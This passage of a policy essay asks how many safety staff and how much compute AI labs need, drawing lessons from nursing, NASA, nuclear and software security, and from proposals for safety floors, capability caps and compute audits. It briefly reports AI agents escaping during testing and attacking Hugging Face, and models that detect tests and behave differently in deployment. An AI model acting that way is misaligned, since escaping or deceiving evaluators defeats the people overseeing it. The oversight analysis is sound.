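The best-known study is Aiken, Clarke and colleagues' *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002). They asked 10,184 nurses in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals how many patients each had looked after on their last shift, and averaged the answers for each hospital. They also examined the records of 232,342 patients who had general, orthopedic or vascular surgery at these hospitals, of whom 4,535 (2.0%) died within 30 days of admission.

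Aiken and colleagues found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death, after adjusting for the patients' health and for each hospital's size, teaching status and technology. The increases compound, so the odds are 31% higher at eight patients per nurse than at four (1.07⁴ = 1.31). The team estimated that this difference would mean five more deaths per 1,000 patients.

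They found no sign that the effect of one extra patient depended on how many the nurse already had. That may look like a constant return to staffing, but the return to each added nurse still diminishes. Suppose a hospital has 240 surgical patients at a time:

| Patients per nurse | Nurses on duty | Deaths avoided per 1,000 patients, compared with the row above | Deaths avoided per added nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
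| 8 | 30 | | |
| 6 | 40 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 60 | 2.3 | 0.12 |

Each of the first ten added nurses prevents about twice as many deaths as each of the next twenty. No lab has a comparable estimate for its safety staff.

The type of staff mattered too. Patient outcomes were not linked to the number of licensed practical nurses, who have less training, or to the number of unlicensed assistants. A study that counted everyone on the ward as nursing staff could have missed much of the effect.

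The main criticism is that the study compares different hospitals at a single point in time, and hospitals with more nurses may be better in other ways. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 14% higher odds of death before adjustment and 7% after adjusting for measured differences. Unmeasured differences, such as surgeons' skill, could account for some of the remaining 7%. Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that only data over time could rule out that poor results cause low staffing.

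Later studies dealt with part of this problem by following the same wards from day to day. *Nurse staffing and inpatient hospital mortality* (2011) covered 197,961 admissions and 176,696 nursing shifts at a single American hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain its result. Each shift that a patient spent on a ward well below its target staffing was associated with about a 2% higher risk of death.

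Two English studies measured staffing against each ward's own average. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* covered 138,133 patients and found that each day of below-average nurse staffing was associated with a 3% higher hazard of death. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covered 626,313 admissions and found an 8% higher hazard of death for each such day in the first five days of a stay.

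Some confounding probably remains. In the smaller English study, deaths were higher when a ward had unusually few nursing assistants and also when it had unusually many. The deaths on wards with many assistants are more likely to reflect wards calling in assistants when their patients are sicker than harm caused by the assistants.

### Legal minimums in California and Queensland

California passed a law in 1999 requiring minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in its hospitals. Interested groups then proposed limits of 3 to 10 patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards. In early 2002 the governor announced a limit of 6, which was to fall to 5 later. The rule took effect in 2004.

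Aiken and colleagues thought the limit was a credible way to reduce deaths, but said their results did not show how many nurses patients need. They could not estimate deaths at ten patients per nurse because too few Pennsylvania hospitals had staffing that low. Their evidence supported having more nurses, but choosing five or six patients per nurse was a political decision.

Evidence on the law's effects is mixed. In 2012 the economists Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor, Melvin Stephens and Lowell Taylor found that hospitals with low staffing before the law increased it afterward. But their patients did no better on the two outcomes the economists examined, pressure sores and deaths after complications.

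A 2016 rule in Queensland, Australia, provided a better test. It required one nurse for every four patients on day shifts in some public hospitals. In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet*, Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals under the rule with 28 others. Their data covered 231,902 patients before the change and 257,253 two years after it, according to Physician's Weekly (2021). The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals under the rule and did not change significantly in the others.

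India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions* reports that one fewer patient per nurse lowers the chances of death and readmission by 7% each and shortens stays by 3%. The effect on deaths is about the same size as in the Pennsylvania study, but the two studies are not fully independent because Linda Aiken and Douglas Sloane worked on both.

The main criticism is that the government chose which hospitals the rule covered, and those hospitals already had more nurses per patient than the others. The rule also lowered their average workload by only about half a patient per nurse. At 7% per patient, that would reduce the odds of death by 3% or 4%, much less than the observed 11%. Chance may explain some of the gap, or something else may have improved in those hospitals at the same time. The design is still stronger than the Pennsylvania study's because it compares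 each group of hospitals with its own earlier record.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% relative difference in a death rate of 2%, a study of hospital staffing needs about 160,000 patients in each of two groups. Hospitals treat enough patients, and enough of them die, for researchers to detect a difference that small. There are also enough hospitals to separate the effect of staffing from the effects of size or technology. When a new law changes staffing, it does so for reasons unrelated to how sick a hospital's patients are that year, whereas a lab may hire safety staff because it has just had an incident.

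### What the shuttle inquiries found

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Columbia broke apart in February 2003 because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Each accident killed seven astronauts, and both inquiries examined NASA's safety staff.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program" that staff cuts had seriously limited safety and quality work at NASA headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Marshall's safety staff had shrunk while the number of flights grew. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent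 a tenth, together about a third of one full-time job.

Figures Senator Al Gore released in 1986 showed that NASA had cut its quality-control staff by about 70% since 1970. The agency's total workforce fell by about a third over the same period, so quality control's share of staff fell by more than half.

The commission also criticized Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center for having their safety offices report to the managers whose work those offices were supposed to check. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued on a conference call that it was too cold to fly. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative. Doubling the safety staff would not have put one on the call, and the engineers taking part already understood the danger.

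The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that was independent of NASA's programs and reported directly to the head of the agency. It said the office should have enough staff to do its job, but gave no number or ratio.

Seventeen years after NASA set up the safety office, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for funding and could not do their own detailed analyses. They had attended the meetings about the foam strike during Columbia's flight but had not challenged the managers' view that it was harmless. The board criticized the workforce cuts of the 1990s, but its main remedies concerned authority. It wanted an independent technical body, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control every exception to the shuttle's safety requirements.

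Both inquiries therefore blamed a shortage of safety staff and their lack of authority, and the Columbia board put more weight on authority. This partly supports those who think a staffing ratio is the wrong measure, but an independent office with a third of one person working on the shuttle could not have done much analysis, whatever its authority.

Inquiries also begin with a failure and look for its causes. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight and Columbia on its 113th. NASA flew the other 111 safely, and an investigation of any of the safe flights might have found a weak safety office too. The reports are good evidence of how a safety staff can fail, but they can't show how often a stronger one would have prevented a disaster.

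OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety into research resembles the arrangement that Rogers' commission criticized, but the safety committee of OpenAI's board sits outside the research organization and can delay a release. How well that works depends on what the committee can find out for itself; the safety staff at the Columbia meetings mostly relied on other people's analysis.

### Minimum crews in nuclear control rooms

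The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant with one operating reactor to have at least four licensed operators on every shift, two of them senior. The minimum is the same whether the plant employs 500 people or 1,000. The rule sets a fixed number of operators, whereas some people cite nuclear plants' spending on safety to argue that labs should give safety a share of their resources, a quarter of their compute.

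Some new reactor designs don't fit the standard rule. A company that wants a different crew has to justify it from the work itself, in roughly these steps:

1. It lists what the crew must do in normal operation and in each type of emergency, and what automatic systems will do.
2. It estimates how long each task takes, when the crew must finish it, and which tasks overlap.
3. It groups the tasks into jobs, which gives a provisional crew.
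4. It puts trained crews through the hardest emergencies in a simulator and measures whether they finish in time, how heavy their workload is, and whether they understand what the plant is doing.

If an emergency requires 27 person-minutes of work in the first ten minutes, the crew needs at least three people. The simulator may show that three are too few, because they lose time talking to each other or because one task can't start until another ends. The company would then have to add an operator or redesign the controls.

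Trials can also lower the minimum. The American company NuScale designed a plant with one control room for up to twelve small reactors. It first planned for six operators, but after further analysis and simulator trials, the commission accepted three in 2021. The reactors can shut down and cool themselves without an operator, so the crew had less to do. A lab that had automated most of its monitoring could make a similar argument for a smaller staff, but it would need trials like NuScale's to support the argument.

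A lab could run such trials for incident response. It could simulate an agent's escape without warning the staff on duty, then time how long they take to isolate the machines, cancel the agent's logins and save the records. If three people take two hours and five take 40 minutes, the lab has evidence for keeping five on call, provided that the 80 minutes saved matter.

Like a task list, a simulator covers only the emergencies that someone has thought of. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, and misleading instruments led the operators to believe that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Their training had not prepared them for that combination of faults, and a larger crew with the same training might have made the same mistake.

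### Security staff per developer

Software companies have a ratio that looks closer to the one in dispute at AI labs. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a long-running survey of how companies keep their software secure. Its researchers interview each company and record the size of its software security group, the specialists who help developers avoid and fix weaknesses.

In the 2012 edition, the 51 companies averaged just under two security specialists for every 100 developers. Together, though, they had about 970 specialists and 218,000 developers, or fewer than half a specialist per 100. The average is higher because it gives every company equal weight, while the combined figure mostly reflects the largest companies, which tend to have lower ratios.

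The two figures would give the invented lab, with its 1,500 technical staff, about 29 safety staff or 7. The lab has 200, but the comparison would be misleading because BSIMM's specialists support a much larger amount of security work that developers do themselves. The same companies also had about 2,000 developers who promoted security within their own teams, and including them would triple the pooled ratio.

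BSIMM describes what companies do and doesn't set a standard. An industry average can't show that staffing is adequate, because the whole industry may have too few people. If every company had one specialist per 100 developers but needed three, each would match the average and all would be understaffed. Companies also volunteer to take part, and many of them already take security seriously, so the average may not represent the industry.

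To judge whether the ratios are adequate, researchers would have to connect them to breaches, as the nursing studies connect ratios to deaths. That is difficult because companies don't discover every breach and attackers prefer some targets to others. A bank, for example, may have many specialists and many attacks because it is an attractive target. The average is still useful for finding outliers, such as a company with a tenth of the usual ratio, which should be able to explain why.

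For the same reason, a lab could be well above the 3.4% average in Olson's count and still have too few safety staff.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, he argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI labs should work like the aviation and nuclear power industries, with careful planning and several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake can't lead to a disaster. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

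Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which the company calls iterative deployment. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as systems become more capable. His examples included the attack on Hugging Face.

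*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which is good evidence that those tests could stop a release. Robinson's complaint was about more than releases, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any decision about a launch.

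Robinson was in a good position to judge how carefully the company worked, though he is one person and was explaining why he had left. He described his former colleagues as smart and hardworking, and blamed the lack of care mostly on the sprint "from one launch to the next". More staff might not help if the company used them to launch faster.

The contrast with older industries is also less sharp than Robinson suggests. Aviation and nuclear power learned many of their rules from accidents, including Three Mile Island. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn while failures are small and reversible, so his case depends on the claim that AI failures are becoming large and irreversible.

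Redundancy does have a staffing cost, because a second safeguard adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a fifth of those failures come from a shared cause that disables every safeguard at once:

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if they are independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared cause |
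|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

If the same cause can make all the safeguards fail, adding a third barely helps. At Anthropic, for example, one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of its contractors' conversations. To avoid shared causes, a lab may need separate teams to build and check its safeguards, which takes more people than having one team build them all. The number of people needed depends much more on how many independent safeguards the lab wants than on the size of its capabilities staff.

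### How much carries over to AI labs

The four industries differ in ways that affect what a lab can learn from them:

| Field | Are the hazards known? | Type of work | How often harm is visible | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital nursing | Mostly | Operations | Often | Legal minimums in some places |
| Space shuttle | Partly | Operations and development | Two disasters in 113 flights | Advice only |
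| Nuclear control rooms | Mostly | Operations | Very rarely, but simulators help | A regulator with inspectors at each plant |
| Software security | Types known, new flaws common | Operations and development | Sometimes, and late | Varies by industry |

Nursing and control rooms are the best guides to a lab's operational work, such as reading alerts, handling abuse and responding to incidents. The hazards in this kind of work are fairly well known. Lab staff now know what it looks like when an agent tries to leave its test environment, just as nurses know the signs of a patient getting worse. More people watching should catch more cases, with diminishing returns, and the lab can measure how quickly they diminish.

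The 2011 nursing study needed only one hospital, so a lab could run a similar study without waiting for data from other labs. It could compare shifts when its response team was short of people with shifts when it was at full strength, and count how long alerts waited and how many harmful actions finished before anyone stepped in. Small failures are frequent enough for this comparison. Anthropic's monitor, for example, blocked about 21,000 agent decisions in August 2026. The comparison would work best with shortages caused by illness or holidays, because an incident can itself pull people away from their posts.

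Disasters are too rare for this method, so a lab would have to use minor failures instead. But the staff who prevent many minor failures may not be the ones who would prevent a catastrophe. NASA had many minor failures to learn from, including damaged seals on earlier flights, but came to treat them as normal because nothing worse had followed.

The shuttle program is the closest match for decisions about releasing a new model. The Columbia board criticized NASA for treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle when it was still experimental, and a lab that releases models every few weeks could make the same mistake. Both inquiries suggest that such a lab should ask whether its safety staff take part in the decision, have their own analysis and can say no before it asks how many of them it needs.

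None of the four cases helps much with alignment research. Nurses and reactor operators apply methods that already work, while alignment researchers are looking for methods that don't yet exist. Robinson argued that the industry hasn't defined alignment, and that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once in use. Nobody can list the tasks needed to solve such a problem or rehearse them in a simulator. So neither a high nurse-to-patient ratio nor the lack of a comparable ratio for alignment is evidence of how large an alignment team should be.

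Outside enforcement is the largest difference between AI labs and the industries with firm staffing rules. Even a legal minimum can fail without it. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but 32.3% of the hospitals in *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* did not comply. The American nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a reactor to shut down.

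AI labs are closer to NASA, which had an outside safety panel that could only advise. After a White House meeting around the time Robinson resigned, AI executives committed to internal controls and outside analysts in place of government rules, Japan Today reported. A government that wanted to copy the nursing rules would also have to decide what its inspectors should check. Inspectors can count the nurses and patients on a ward, and they could count the people on a lab's incident-response shift in much the same way, but they couldn't tell by looking whether a researcher was working on safety or capabilities.

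## Proposed minimum shares for safety and how they could be checked

Recent proposals for a minimum safety share set it in compute, while the best-known older proposal set it in money. One reason for using compute is that a lab can log every job its chips run, whereas an inspector can't see what a researcher is thinking about. The proposed minimums range from 25% to a third. Another plan instead limits capabilities research to 15% or 20% of all compute. Nobody appears to have derived any of these numbers from a measurement of what the added safety work would achieve.

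### One-third of research budgets

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They had made the same request in an October 2023 draft.

They based their case partly on an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. That is a reason to spend more, but it doesn't favor a third over a tenth or a half. They also described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, so the number seems to reflect the principle that safety deserves about as much effort as capabilities. If each received a third of the budget, the remaining third would have to go to something else, such as product development.

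The invented lab spends $750 million a year on its 1,500 technical staff and $3 billion on research compute, for a total of $3.75 billion. To spend one-third of that on safety, it would have to raise its safety spending from $190 million (5%) to $1.25 billion, more than six times as much. A lab that counted its dual-purpose work as safety would need a smaller increase, and the phrase "ethical use" is broad enough to allow this.

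No frontier lab appears to have adopted the one-third minimum. OpenAI's 20% pledge came before it was proposed, and Anthropic's 6% of research compute is far below a third.

### A quarter of compute at a set capability

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposed a minimum that takes effect later. ptd is a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score. Labs would commit to giving safety 25% of their compute by the time models reach 205, and more as capabilities rise further.

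ptd derives the trigger score of 205 by comparing the most damaging AI attack so far with Chernobyl, which did about $700 billion of damage. ptd takes that attack to be a 2026 hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which did about $3–6 billion of damage. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that models could complete. Going from $4.5 billion, the midpoint of the Binance estimate, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, and adding 36 to 169 gives 205.

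The damage estimate hardly affects the trigger, which is 208 with an estimate of $3 billion and 203 with $6 billion. The doubling assumption matters much more. The trigger would be 191 if danger doubled every 3 points and 242 if it doubled every 10. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

For the 25%, ptd cites sources on nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20–30% of capital costs at the lower bound, and picks the midpoint. There are several problems with carrying this over to a lab:

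- Capital cost is what it takes to build a plant. A lab's compute is something it uses every day, mostly for research and customers, so the two percentages have different bases.
- The nuclear share is a result of design decisions. Regulators say what a plant must withstand, engineers design equipment to meet that, and the share comes out at the end. If a plant costs $8 billion, $2 billion of it for safety, and everything else becomes half as expensive, safety's share rises from 25% to 40% with no change in the protection.
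- The equipment works. Engineers know how to build an emergency cooling system, but nobody yet knows how to align a model much more capable than people, so the same share could buy far less.
- Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment building of the kind usual in Western plants. The $700 billion is therefore damage from a plant that lacked some of the protection that modern safety spending pays for.

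The nuclear figure gives little reason to prefer 25% to 10% or 50%, though none of this makes 25% too high or too low. ptd's better argument is political. ptd calls 25% obviously not enough, but defends it as a demand that labs might accept and that would set a precedent for stronger ones. That is a reasonable bargaining position, though the requirement may take effect late. ptd cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top human experts, which is only one doubling after the trigger on ptd's scale.

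### Floors and caps

The AI Futures Project has published two plans that would change the split much more. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests two minimums for American companies, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. If both are shares of the same total, at most 5% is left for capabilities research and everything else. ptd's figure is also 25%, but it leaves the lab free to use the other 75% as it likes.

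In November Dean and Larsen proposed a 15% cap on capabilities research instead. The figure comes from their estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare a more durable policy. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

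Limiting all capabilities research is a stronger measure than limiting large training runs. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a lab delays its training runs but keeps improving its methods, the unused improvements build up. Progress could then come in a burst when training resumes, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime.

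A cap doesn't require a lab to do more safety work. Dean and Larsen's illustration, which uses a cap of about 20%, shows where the freed compute might go. The last column is a different split that would also comply:

| Use of compute | Before the cap | Dean and Larsen's example | All freed compute to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 65% |
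| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get 32 of the 46 freed percentage points and other research gets 7. They describe this other research as safety research, but define it as any research with minimal effects on capabilities.

The last column also shows why the denominator matters. Safety research stays at 4% of all compute, but its share of research compute rises from 6% to 17% because capabilities research has shrunk. A lab could therefore get much closer to a required minimum share of research compute without doing any more safety research.

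Under a floor, by contrast, a lab whose compute triples in a year can raise safety's share from 6% to 25% and still more than double the compute it spends on capabilities. A floor therefore makes more sense for people who mainly want more safety research, and a cap for those who mainly want more time. Extra time may help safety too, as it does in Gan's model, but only if someone uses it for safety research.

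### Logging, classifying, publishing and auditing

Any of these rules needs a way for outsiders to learn how a lab uses its compute. Lifland proposes verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a lab regularly reports what it uses its compute for and an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen set out how it could work.

A lab first logs every job in a database, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code, the data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Without those links, an agent that launched 500 experiments could look like one small job. For customer traffic, the lab records whether the conversations feed into training. It also keeps the transcripts, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

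The lab then adds up the chip hours. It converts them to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and other work. The lab also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, machines that have broken down and new machines not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks, with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute classified this way were really for capabilities, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 was mislabelled. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45% in one report but close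 to 100% over a year. This check works only if readers can recognize a mislabelled project from its description.

According to Lifland, the auditor must check that the visible compute is split the way the lab claims. The auditor must also make sure there is no hidden compute, since a lab could break the rules there even if it followed them all on the visible machines.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, a check for hidden work in which verifiers add up the computing use they have confirmed and subtract it from the total available. A lab with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its logs account for 32 million, the missing 1.6 million could mean that about 4,800 chips were working in secret the whole time.

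The subtraction is harder when labs report calculations rather than hours. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who didn't know this would find a large gap where nothing was wrong, but could miss a real violation by allowing too much for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to account for the declared jobs, such as assuming that each ran efficiently or comparing them with the physical signatures that different kinds of computing leave.

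Outsiders can't do any of this from public data. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that labs rarely publish even the compute used to train each model. Epoch AI's estimates of it can be off by up to a factor of 30, and half the models on the chart she discusses have no estimate. She adds that companies already know this figure because they need it for regulatory reporting.

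Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to its internal risk assessors' and to have them monitor measures such as its compute split. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that this work had begun. This is a promising start, but it depends on the company's continued consent, and Anthropic had dropped the compute split from METR's assessment that autumn.

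Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry a penalty. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or under a stronger regulation. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about a framework, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute. False financial statements can lead to shareholder lawsuits and criminal charges. Dean and Larsen expect this kind of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves.

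### Deciding what counts as capabilities

Classifying the work is the hardest step because most of the rules depend on it. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capabilities activities. Limiting these activities should substantially slow AI progress, the limit should still have this effect if companies redescribe their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

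The simplest definition that passes is to count everything a lab does as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated one for two reasons. Labs can then use their remaining compute to improve safety, and serving outside customers spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their rules come to roughly this:

- Narrow safety work and narrow product development don't count as capabilities.
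- If a case is doubtful, count it as capabilities.
- Don't spend much effort on activities that use little compute, because they barely affect the total.
- If auditors find the exemptions for safety and product work too hard to apply, drop one or both.

They prefer to over-count capabilities work because wrongly counting a harmless experiment uses up only a little of the room under a lab's cap, while a loophole for such work could stop the cap from slowing anyone down.

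Dean and Larsen's test is just as strict, and it covers data filtering and using AI models internally to help with capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions would almost certainly count.

This strictness has a drawback for safety that its supporters don't emphasize enough. Under a 15% cap, safety work that also improves models has to compete for the same 15% as work that only improves them. A lab with a product to ship might cut the safety work first. Adding a minimum share for safety work wouldn't protect this dual-purpose work unless the minimum used a looser definition that counted it.

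Lifland and colleagues avoid the classification problem in a different way. Their 25% is for "transparent" safety research, meaning the lab must publish all code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors check whether the work was published, so they don't have to judge whether it is really about safety. A lab would have little reason to put valuable capabilities work in this category, because its competitors could copy it.

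But the exceptions would have to cover safety work that is dangerous to publish, and someone would have to decide which projects qualify. Publication also doesn't ensure that a project is useful.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give labs a strong incentive to cheat. With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure of this kind. Their summary of the claim doesn't say what it is 6% of. Applied to their example of a lab before any cap, the possible readings are far apart:

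| If the error is 6% of | It equals this share of all compute | Compared with safety research at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6% | Larger than all of it |
| Capabilities research | 4% | About the same size |
| Safety research | 0.2% | A small part of it |

The base seems most likely to be all compute, since the auditor is looking for capabilities work anywhere in the company. An error of that size would be tolerable for a cap, because a lab that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from 66%.

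An audit that could be off by six percentage points of a lab's total compute would be poor at measuring safety research at today's levels. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic gives to safety could be only 3% of its total compute, which is half the possible error. An auditor couldn't tell whether a lab at that level had doubled its safety research or stopped it. A 25% floor would be easier to check, although a lab that reported 25% might be giving only 19%.

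The 6% limit also rests on argument, and no lab has built the system it applies to. An auditor could test the limit by having a team inside a lab try to hide a known amount of capabilities work, then measuring how much the audit missed.

### Meeting a share without adding safety

The easiest way for a lab to meet a minimum share is to relabel existing work as safety. Suppose the invented lab uses 3% of its research compute for safety and another 10% to train models to follow instructions. If it reclassifies that training as safety, it can report 13%. If it also describes its data filtering, which uses another 12%, as the removal of harmful material, it can report 25% without changing how it uses its compute. The strict rules above would exclude both, and checking a random sample of projects would probably reveal the relabelling. Labs would still disagree about borderline cases, such as a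 project to stop a coding agent from cheating, which makes the agent both safer and more useful.

Waste is harder to catch because the work really is about safety. The lab could repeat the same safety tests until they used 25% of its research compute. If it spends $3 billion a year on research compute, raising the safety share from 3% to 25% this way would cost $660 million a year. Few companies would choose to waste that much, but a lab without enough good safety projects might do it to comply. An auditor could ask what each repetition added, though some repetition is sensible when testing for rare failures.

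People who want a slowdown might not mind much if a lab wastes compute on pointless tests, since that compute isn't improving its models. In that case the minimum share is working as a cap on the compute used to improve models. Setting that cap directly would be more open about the goal and would let customers use the compute that would otherwise be wasted.

A lab could also meet a minimum share of chip-hours by giving safety staff its oldest chips. Suppose it has 1,000 new chips and 1,000 old ones, and each new chip does three times the work of an old one. Giving safety staff 500 old chips would provide 25% of the chip-hours but only 12.5% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen's conversion to a common unit solves this, provided the conversion ratios are fair. They would require labs to publish the ratios.

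Labs would be most tempted to count product work as safety. A lab needs a filter for abusive images whether or not anyone sets a minimum, because customers and advertisers demand one. If the filter counts as safety, a lab with a large consumer business can meet the minimum with little research into more serious risks. Dean and Larsen's example lists classifiers on a separate line, so readers can exclude them. But Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow product development from the capabilities total, so a line for "non-capabilities research" could include a new shopping feature as well as interpretability. A minimum would therefore need its own definition of safety and couldn't count everything that the cap on capabilities excludes.

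Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified capabilities work and about compute outside the company, such as when a lab pays another firm to run its experiments. Either can happen without an outright lie, so Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly deny both.

### Duties already in force

Governments and companies have so far agreed only to commitments weaker than a minimum share. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out its other commitments, which mostly concern assessing severe risks and setting thresholds for them.

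The commitments don't define "sufficient". Companies that sign agree to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their promises, except where the information would increase risk or is commercially sensitive. The commitments require no headcount, compute figure or audit, and set no penalty. xAI signed, and about a year later it reported four people on its technical safety teams. It is impossible to say whether that broke the promise, because the company could reply that four were sufficient for what it had committed to do.

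The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise that their management will oversee the allocation of resources appropriate to the risks from their models, including people, money, access to information and computing power. The code also calls for adequate staff and compute for the teams that evaluate models.

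Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs has to state in its safety framework who is responsible for managing risk, and the European Commission's AI Office can request documents. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

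A company can comply with the code with a safety share of 2% or 20%, as long as it can defend that share as appropriate, and it doesn't have to publish the number. A workload estimate would be natural evidence that the share is appropriate, since it connects the staff to the tasks in the company's own framework. The AI Office could ask for one without any change in the law, and could compare several companies' answers to see which had never made the calculation.

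### The case against any fixed share

A fixed share doesn't adjust when the need for safety work changes, and in Gan's model a lab reduces risk most by spending heavily on safety at the start. But this may be a small drawback, since Gan also found that committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research will work does little harm, unless that research also advances capabilities.

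A minimum share can also exceed what a lab can use. The invented lab's 80 safety researchers now have $90 million of compute, or $1.1 million each. A floor of 25% would give them $750 million, or $9.4 million each. Unless the lab hired many more researchers or had AI agents that could run good experiments on their own, much of that compute would go to projects it had previously thought not worth running. Raising the floor gradually over two or three years would reduce this problem.

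Several people prefer rules that don't set a safety share. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a lab could keep its loss steady and still build a much more capable model.

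Another option is a deployment lag, under which a lab may use only models at least a set number of months old for its AI research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged compute caps about as good or slightly better. They thought a combination would be best, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more benefit in the long run. Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. A lab could then choose any staffing that kept the risk within the limit. But this approach depends on subjective estimates and needs more preparation, so they put it last, after simpler measures such as a temporary pause on improving capabilities and minimum compute shares.

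Amodei's outline for legislation does not include a minimum share for safety among its five parts, which are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing.

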